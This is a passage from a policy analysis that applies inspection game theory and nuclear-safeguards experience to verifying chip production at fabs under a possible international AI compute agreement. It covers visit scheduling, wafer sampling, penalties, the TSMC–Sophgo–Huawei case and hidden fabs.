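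The inspector can solve the problem by fixing only the average number of visits and deciding each month independently, for example by tossing a coin every month to average six visits a year. A visit in March then doesn't make one in April any less likely, so the operator learns nothing about the next visit by counting past ones. He faces a 50 percent detection probability whenever he cheats, and the ordinary deterrence threshold applies to every month. In the two-period game with equal stakes, his expected gain falls from 1/3 to zero.

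The drawback is that the number of visits is unpredictable. With a monthly coin toss, it is between three and nine in 96 percent of years, and Krieger and Avenhaus warn that the method may take more money or effort. An inspectorate responsible for several fabs could cope more easily, because many visits at one fab would often be offset by few at another in the same year.

This is consistent with Avenhaus and Krieger's monograph, which finds that the operator expects the same payoff under both methods in a model where the operator has to cheat exactly once. In that model, if the inspector saves the last visit for the last period, an operator who has waited until then has to cheat in the period being inspected. A fab operator would instead comply and try again the next year.

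### How soon does detection have to come?

In Dresher's game, the inspector either catches the violation in the period when it happens or never catches it. Avenhaus and Krieger call this a critical time model and contrast it with "playing for time" models, in which the inspector will eventually find the violation and wants to do so as early as possible. Both kinds of model come from the IAEA's aims, which include timely detection and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The IAEA bases its critical times on how long it would take to turn a material into weapon components, from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium.

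The abstract of *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* describes a typical playing-for-time problem. Inspectors take a full inventory at the end of each year, which is certain to reveal any diversion. Visits during the year can only make detection happen sooner.

Suppose the inspector makes one such visit and misses nothing, and the operator can see the visit happen. If the operator starts cheating on the first day of the year, the inspector finds out at the visit. If he starts just after the visit, the inspector finds out at the end of the year. The inspector's best choice is to come exactly halfway through the year, which limits the delay to six months. Three evenly spaced visits limit it to three months. The operator gains nothing by knowing the dates in advance, whereas in Dresher's game a predictable visit would be useless.

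Secrecy helps if the operator can't see the check at all, for instance because the inspector reads instruments remotely. In a model that Avenhaus and Krieger take from Diamond, one randomly timed check cuts the average delay before detection to 12/e months, or about 4.4. The inspector never checks in the last 4.4 months, when the year-end inventory is already close. In Dresher's game with one visit, by contrast, the inspector is most likely to visit in the last period.

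An earlier study by Krieger and Avenhaus found that the expected detection time is the same whether the inspectorate fixes all its visit dates in advance or chooses them one at a time, so it can use whichever method is easier to organise. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) finds that when visits can miss cheating, the best dates are no longer easy to guess, and the inspectorate can reach a given expected detection time with either a few thorough visits or many superficial ones.

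Relying on eventual detection works better at a nuclear store than at a fab, because a seal broken in March is still broken in December. At a fab, the inspector needs to find mislabeled wafers before their dies leave the plant, since afterward they are no longer there to inspect. Late detection would also be of limited use because 6,000 chips could perform the banned amount of computation in about two days.

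### Three months on the production line

The inspector has more time for this than the monthly figures imply. At one or two days per layer, a wafer with 60 patterned layers would spend two to four months in the fab. Three months is a reasonable assumption for an advanced chip, although the time varies with the product and how busy the plant is. A fab processing 10,000 wafers a month would then have 30,000 in process at any moment.

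Suppose the inspector samples these unfinished wafers instead of the finished ones, and can recognise a forbidden design at any stage. A batch started in one month can then be sampled in three different months. With 100 checks every month, the chance of detection stays the same, because the batch is subject to three times as many checks but each wafer is only a third as likely to be in any one sample.

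The long production time makes a campaign much easier to detect when visits are rare. With 400 checks in each of three random months, the inspector has a 62 percent chance of visiting during the three months the batch is in production, and the chance of detecting the campaign rises from 25 to 48 percent. The trickle leaves about 25 undeclared wafers in process at every visit, and the chance of detecting it stays at about 64 percent. The campaign is still the better choice for the operator, but by a much smaller margin.

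The operator would also find it harder to wait until the visits have run out, because he needs three clear months rather than one. If the agreement guaranteed at least one visit in every three-month period, on an unpredictable date, no batch could pass through the plant without an inspector having a chance to sample it. The operator might still move the forbidden lots out of sight if he had enough warning. The IAEA similarly worries that a state might use declared nuclear plants for undeclared purposes. *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agency schedules some inspections there at random and gives only short notice.

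If the agreement caps the number of chips, the production time doesn't help the inspector. The wafers are legitimate until the operator falsifies the final electrical test results, and the diverted dies could leave the fab a few days later. The agreement could restore the inspector's chance of detecting the diversion by requiring the fab to keep all rejected dies until after the next visit.

### A trickle too small to measure

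Under a cap, the operator can also hide his cheating in the measurement error by spreading it over time. He could take an average of 1.5 dies per lot for ten months, instead of 15 per lot for one month, and still end up with 6,000.

Suppose the inspector re-measures 40 lots every month, with the same errors as before, and calculates the difference statistic. The inspector could test each month's figure separately or wait and test the ten-month total. For a fair comparison, the alarm limits for either method should give an honest fab a 5 percent chance of any false alarm in the ten months.

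| How the operator takes 6,000 dies | Alarm from monthly tests | Alarm from the ten-month total |
|---|---|---|
| 15 from every lot for one month | 74% | 26% |
| Four emptied lots in one month | 38% | 32% |
| 1.5 from every lot for ten months | 12% | 26% |

Cheating a little at a time is easily the operator's best choice against monthly tests. Testing the ten-month total more than doubles the chance of catching it, much as adding up the lots helped within a single month. But the combined error over ten months is larger than the error in one, so the total is a poor test for a short campaign.

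Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, study the same choice for a nuclear plant that balances its accounts at the end of each period. The operator must divert a fixed critical amount but can divide it among the periods in any way. If only eventual detection matters, the inspector's equilibrium strategy is to test the cumulative total. The operator then gains nothing by dividing the amount one way rather than another, as the first and third rows of the table illustrate. Their model has no counterpart to emptied lots, because the plant's balance covers all the material rather than a sample.

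By the time the ten-month total raises an alarm, however, the operator already has most of the chips. Avenhaus and Zamir also consider a game in which early detection matters and the operator can abandon the diversion if an interim balance looks suspicious. They found its equations too complex to solve exactly, so they used numerical solutions. A fab operator could likewise stop when the running total neared the alarm limit and keep the dies he had already taken.

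If the inspector re-measured 160 lots a month instead of 40, the chance of catching the trickle from the total would rise to 64 percent. This assumes that errors are independent from month to month. If the test equipment also has the shared error of 5 dies per lot from the earlier example, and nobody corrects it for ten months, that error alone adds 20,000 dies of uncertainty to the total. The chance of catching the trickle with 40 lots a month then falls to about 9 percent.

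## What the gains and penalties are in practice, and whether inspection has deterred

The calculations so far have used assumed values for what the operator gains by cheating undetected and loses if caught. No international agreement yet covers a fab, so the nearest evidence comes from chip prices, the fines that companies have paid under US export law, and about fifty years of nuclear inspections.

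### What are 6,000 dies worth?

If a leading-edge wafer costs the fab's customer about $17,000, the running example's 100 wafers are worth about $1.7 million. Nvidia's H100 accelerator contains one large die and has typically sold for roughly $25,000 to $40,000. At $30,000 each, accelerators made with the 6,000 dies from those wafers would be worth $180 million. These prices are rough. Much of the gap between the two totals pays for memory, packaging, design work and Nvidia's profit, so the bare dies are worth something in between. Nvidia's newer Blackwell accelerators need two large dies each, so 6,000 dies would make only 3,000 accelerators, worth $120 million at $40,000 each.

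US export rules give some idea of how much computing power a government thinks worth controlling. A rule of November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100s. If each undeclared die yields one chip of that class, 6,000 dies are about eight times the limit. An earlier rule, never enforced and now rescinded, would have allowed most countries about 50,000 H100-equivalents each, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The 6,000 dies would have been about 12 percent of that allowance.

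They would matter little to a leading AI company. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) put the largest training clusters at about 100,000 chips in October 2024, and clusters have grown since.

A company can value the dies at their sale price, but a state is more likely to consider what the same computing power would cost from another source. While it can buy or rent chips abroad, secret dies save it no more than the market price. The November rule is meant to close the rental route, including access through intermediaries (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If an agreement closed every legal route, there would be no market price, and the dies' value would depend on how much computing power other states had. Six thousand chips would matter little against rivals with hundreds of thousands, but if every other state had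 stopped training large models, they would be enough for a forbidden training run. A stricter agreement therefore makes the same dies more tempting to a state.

### What companies have paid

In February 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) announced a settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-making machines. BIS alleged that the company had shipped machines through South Korea to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, without a licence. According to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*, the penalty was $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods (about $126 million). A month earlier, the engineering firm Exyte had agreed to pay $1.5 million after reporting itself, about half the value of the goods (about $2.8 million), according to Mondaq's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC*.

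Both companies had already made their sales or transfers when they were penalized. A company that keeps its profit loses on average only if the chance of a penalty is greater than the profit divided by the penalty. If profit is half the value of the goods, a penalty at Applied Materials' rate would deter a seller who expected more than a 25 percent chance of paying it, while a penalty at Exyte's rate would need more than a 93 percent chance.

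Neither company closely resembles an operator who forges wafer records. Applied Materials had argued that assembly in South Korea took the machines outside US jurisdiction, and the bureau blamed Exyte's violations on inadequate compliance controls. A deliberate forger might face a harsher penalty, but even a heavy penalty deters less when it comes years later. The last shipment in the Applied Materials case was in July 2022, three and a half years before the settlement. A company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year would weigh a fine four years away at about two thirds of its amount.

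Fines may not deter a fab that cheats on its government's orders, because the government can cover the fines. Patel and colleagues put Chinese state funding for Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, at $30 billion in a single year. A serious loss for such a fab would have to come from other governments.

### From an alarm to a penalty

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that a state will not be deterred, however likely detection is, if it expects to discourage, evade or absorb the response to its cheating. He made this argument in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), before anyone had built a mathematical theory of inspections. His 1961 essay "After Detection—What?" is the classic statement of it.

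*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes two kinds of military response that Iklé considered. Restorative measures put the injured side back where it would have been without an agreement. Iklé thought they would deter little, since a caught cheater might be no worse off than if it had never signed. He summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures go further, but the injured side then has to pay for new weapons and risk a faster arms race.

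In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, the threat of restarting the race was enough to deter cheating because both countries preferred the pause. Iklé's objection applies to a state that never valued the agreement. That state loses nothing if the race resumes, so without some further penalty, the detection probability needed to deter it is 100 percent.

An alarm at a fab leads to a penalty, however heavy, only if other governments accept the evidence, blame the operator and act. Roberts gives examples of how this can fail. In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but could not persuade many of its own allies. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to impose penalties. Those that accept it may not feel threatened. Middle Eastern members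 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's.

A mislabeled wafer is better evidence than an intelligence report because several laboratories can examine it, provided the fab lets it leave the building. Responsibility is harder to establish because the operator can blame a clerk or a customer, and the wafer does not show who gave the order.

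Suppose, for illustration, that after a true alarm the violation is confirmed 90 percent of the time, that a confirmed violation is attributed to the operator 80 percent of the time, and that governments act on 70 percent of attributed violations. The probability q that a detected violation leads to the penalty is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

How much this raises the deterrence threshold depends on what happens to the dies in the meantime. If the operator keeps them unless governments impose the penalty, cheating stops paying when

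P > d/(q(b + d)),

where P is the detection probability, d the gain and b the loss, as before. If the inspector can seize all the undeclared dies as soon as the alarm sounds, the operator loses the gain even when no penalty follows, and the condition is

P > d/(qb + d).

| Gain if undetected : loss if penalised | Penalty certain after detection | Operator keeps dies unless penalised | Inspector seizes dies at the alarm |
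|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 10 | 9.1% | 18.0% | 16.6% |
| 1 : 4 | 20% | 39.7% | 33.2% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 99.2% | 66.5% |
| 4 : 1 | 80% | Impossible | 88.8% |

In the third row, if the operator gains nothing until it has hidden 100 wafers, the inspector needs about 470 checks a month, compared with 70 when the penalty was certain. Seizing the dies reduces that to about 110.

If each wafer adds equally to the gain, letting the operator keep the dies weakens deterrence more. Making the first hidden wafer unprofitable no longer deters hiding many, because the operator has a 49.6 percent chance of keeping everything even when detection is certain. With a penalty worth 100 wafers, an operator who hides 102 or more expects to profit however many wafers the inspector checks. If the inspector can seize all the hidden wafers, 195 checks a month deter every quantity, compared with 100 when the penalty was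 certain.

An inspector who finds one mislabeled wafer doesn't know where the others are, so seizing them means holding the month's output until someone has checked it all. A false alarm would therefore be very expensive for an honest fab, unless the inspector re-examined the suspect wafer first.

### Dies made for Sophgo and found at Huawei

The nearest real case to a mislabeled wafer came to light in late 2024, after the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. US rules had restricted chip supplies to Huawei since 2020. TSMC had made such dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei.

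Published accounts blame the false declaration on the customer, not the fab. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei got around TSMC's weak checks on end customers. If so, an inspector who compared wafers with the fab's records would probably have found nothing wrong, because the wafers carried the design that Sophgo had ordered. The inspector would have had to find out whether that design was a forbidden accelerator and where the chips were going, which a larger sample of wafers would not have shown.

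The quantity was far above the running example's goal of 6,000 dies. Patel and colleagues estimated in October 2024 that Huawei had obtained thousands of leading-edge wafers through Sophgo, Bitmain and other Chinese firms. At 60 dies per wafer, each thousand wafers would hold 60,000 dies, ten times the goal quantity. The highest estimates that circulated in 2025 were two million dies or more.

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the US government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist. Sources told Reuters that TSMC might be fined $1 billion or more, according to Tweakers' Dutch report *Reuters: TSMC krijgt mogelijk miljard dollar boete*. Spread over two million dies, a $1 billion fine would be $500 per die, which is a lot compared with what a fab charges for a die but little compared with the price of a finished accelerator.

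The penalties also fell, or threatened to fall, on companies other than Huawei, which had gained the most. Huawei was already under US restrictions and had less left to lose. A penalty on TSMC gives it a reason to check its customers more carefully but does not directly reduce Huawei's reward for finding another front company.

The United States also responded by changing what fabs must do. CSIS explains that fabs had struggled to detect customers who misrepresented how powerful a design was. A January 2025 rule requires a fab to obtain a statement of the chip's performance from an approved or authorised designer or packaging firm, or else treat the chip as controlled. The rule covers all processors and similar logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre or more advanced processes. The November 2026 rule left fabs with fewer ways to clear chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised,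 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Within days, TSMC had reportedly paused several shipments to review them. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, relaying Nikkei Asia, says the delays also affected designers outside China, including makers of chips for phones and cars. Most of them had presumably done nothing wrong, so for them the tighter checks worked like a false alarm. A fab agreement that treated every unusual wafer as suspect would cause similar delays.

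### What states did under nuclear safeguards

The IAEA sets its goals as a required probability of detecting the loss of a given quantity of material within a given time. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, uses 90 percent for declared facilities where the agency applies all its measures. By the simple threshold formula, that probability deters any state whose gain from success would be less than nine times its loss if caught. If only 50.4 percent of detected violations led to a penalty, and the state kept the material in the remaining cases, the same inspections would deter only a state whose gain was less than about 0.8 times its loss.

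Baker's April 2023 review, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a state's declared nuclear material. Baker inferred this from a wide range of sources, none of which mentions such an attempt. The review predates the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, which disrupted inspections there.

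States did cheat in other ways. According to Baker, seven pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as members barred from having them. Four of these, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, built secret facilities that the IAEA failed to detect under its comprehensive safeguards, which had concentrated on declared plants and were not designed to find hidden ones.

North Korea shows that detection alone may not be enough. Soon after it accepted comprehensive safeguards, inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it claimed. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty and later acquired nuclear weapons.

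Estimating the chance of finding a hidden facility is much harder than estimating the chance of finding a missing item. Listner and colleagues suggest four methods. The simplest is to assume that a full set of measures would have the same 90 percent chance of detection at undeclared sites as at declared ones, but they concede that validating such a figure is nearly impossible. Another is to divide the number of past cases that were detected by the total number of past cases.

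The detection rate in Baker's cases depends on what counts as detection. The IAEA investigated secret facilities in Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. The first three investigations began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq the IAEA had special powers after the 1991 Gulf War. The estimated rate is therefore zero out of four if only the IAEA's routine methods count, but 100 percent if discovery by anyone counts, because nobody can include the facilities that are still secret.

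After these failures, states began to adopt an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and makes it easier to investigate suspicions. Baker found no known case of a state under such a protocol building or operating a secret plant to produce nuclear fuel or weapons material, although the IAEA discovered other undeclared activities in Iran. But almost no state is known to have pursued a bomb while under one, so the stronger system is nearly untested.

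### Deterred, displaced or never tempted?

The absence of large diversions could mean that inspections deterred them, that states moved their cheating elsewhere, or that few states wanted to cheat. Most members of the treaty have had no known interest in a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence that inspections work.

That explanation fails for the seven that did pursue weapons. They apparently left the safeguarded material alone, or took only tiny amounts, and fear of detection may be one reason. But they also had a practical reason to build secret plants, because diverted reactor fuel would still need processing. Ordinary reactor fuel must be enriched further before it can be used in a weapon, and plutonium must be chemically extracted from spent fuel.

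Iraq provides some evidence for deterrence. Its government planned to divert uranium from a safeguarded reactor after its invasion of Kuwait had provoked an international backlash, when exposure could add little to its troubles. It dropped the plan only when coalition bombing destroyed other equipment it needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. The plan fits the threshold formula, which predicts that a state is more likely to cheat when it has less to lose. But Iraq also had more to gain, because the approaching war made a weapon more urgent.

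Yugoslavia also planned to use material from its civilian programme, but cancelled its weapons project before reaching that stage. Displacement seems the best explanation for the four states that built secret facilities, with inspections as only one reason for it.

### When a hidden fab is cheaper

Wafer sampling can deter a state from cheating at its declared fab, but the state may build another fab instead. Listner and colleagues' method for comparing such routes scores each one for technical difficulty, time and cost, with higher scores for less attractive routes. The most attractive route has a gain of 1, and a route with twice its score has a gain of one half. The state weighs each route's gain against the chance of being caught.

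Suppose undetected cheating at the declared fab, the state's best route, gains it 1, and the penalty for being caught by any route is also 1. If the detection probability there is 90 percent, the expected payoff is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A hidden fab gains the state 0.5, but if its detection probability is 30 percent, the expected payoff is 0.35 − 0.30 = +0.05, so the state builds the hidden fab. Raising detection at the declared fab to 99 percent would not change that choice. The state would be deterred from cheating by either route if detection at the hidden fab rose above one third.

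A hidden fab gives inspectors several chances to detect it. The state has to buy machines, put up a building, obtain masks and materials, and find memory and packaging for the dies. If each of five such steps has an independent 20 percent chance of exposing the fab, the overall detection probability is 67 percent.

A new fab is also expensive. Patel and colleagues estimated that a network of fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chip-making machines in 2024 alone. That is about 40 times the value of the running example's 6,000 chips, at $30,000 per finished accelerator. A state would not spend that much to make 6,000 chips, but it might to make hundreds of thousands over several years. Patel and colleagues also found that several of these fabs were visible in satellite images, so building at that scale is hard to conceal.

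A state may be able to cheat more cheaply by using a plant it already has. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings connected by an automated track that can move wafers between them. One faced strict US controls because it made advanced chips, while the other could import many of the same machines because it officially made only older types. The owners had to hide only what the second building was for. Even before the TSMC case became public, Huawei was getting more of its AI dies from SMIC than from TSMC, and the SMIC dies took tens of thousands of wafers. A fab agreement would therefore have to cover any plant that could make forbidden chips with machines it has or could borrow from a neighboring plant.

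To find secret fabs, Baker suggests using satellites to watch for construction, monitoring sales of machines and materials, and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice. Sales records are not enough by themselves because, as Patel and colleagues point out, a buyer can have a machine delivered to a warehouse and later move it to any fab. Inspectors would have to keep checking that each machine was still at the location its owner had declared.

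An inspectorate that has already made cheating at the declared fab unprofitable would do better to spend additional money on these checks than on sampling more wafers. It would still have to sample some wafers, because otherwise a state could safely cheat at its declared fab instead of spending billions on a hidden one.
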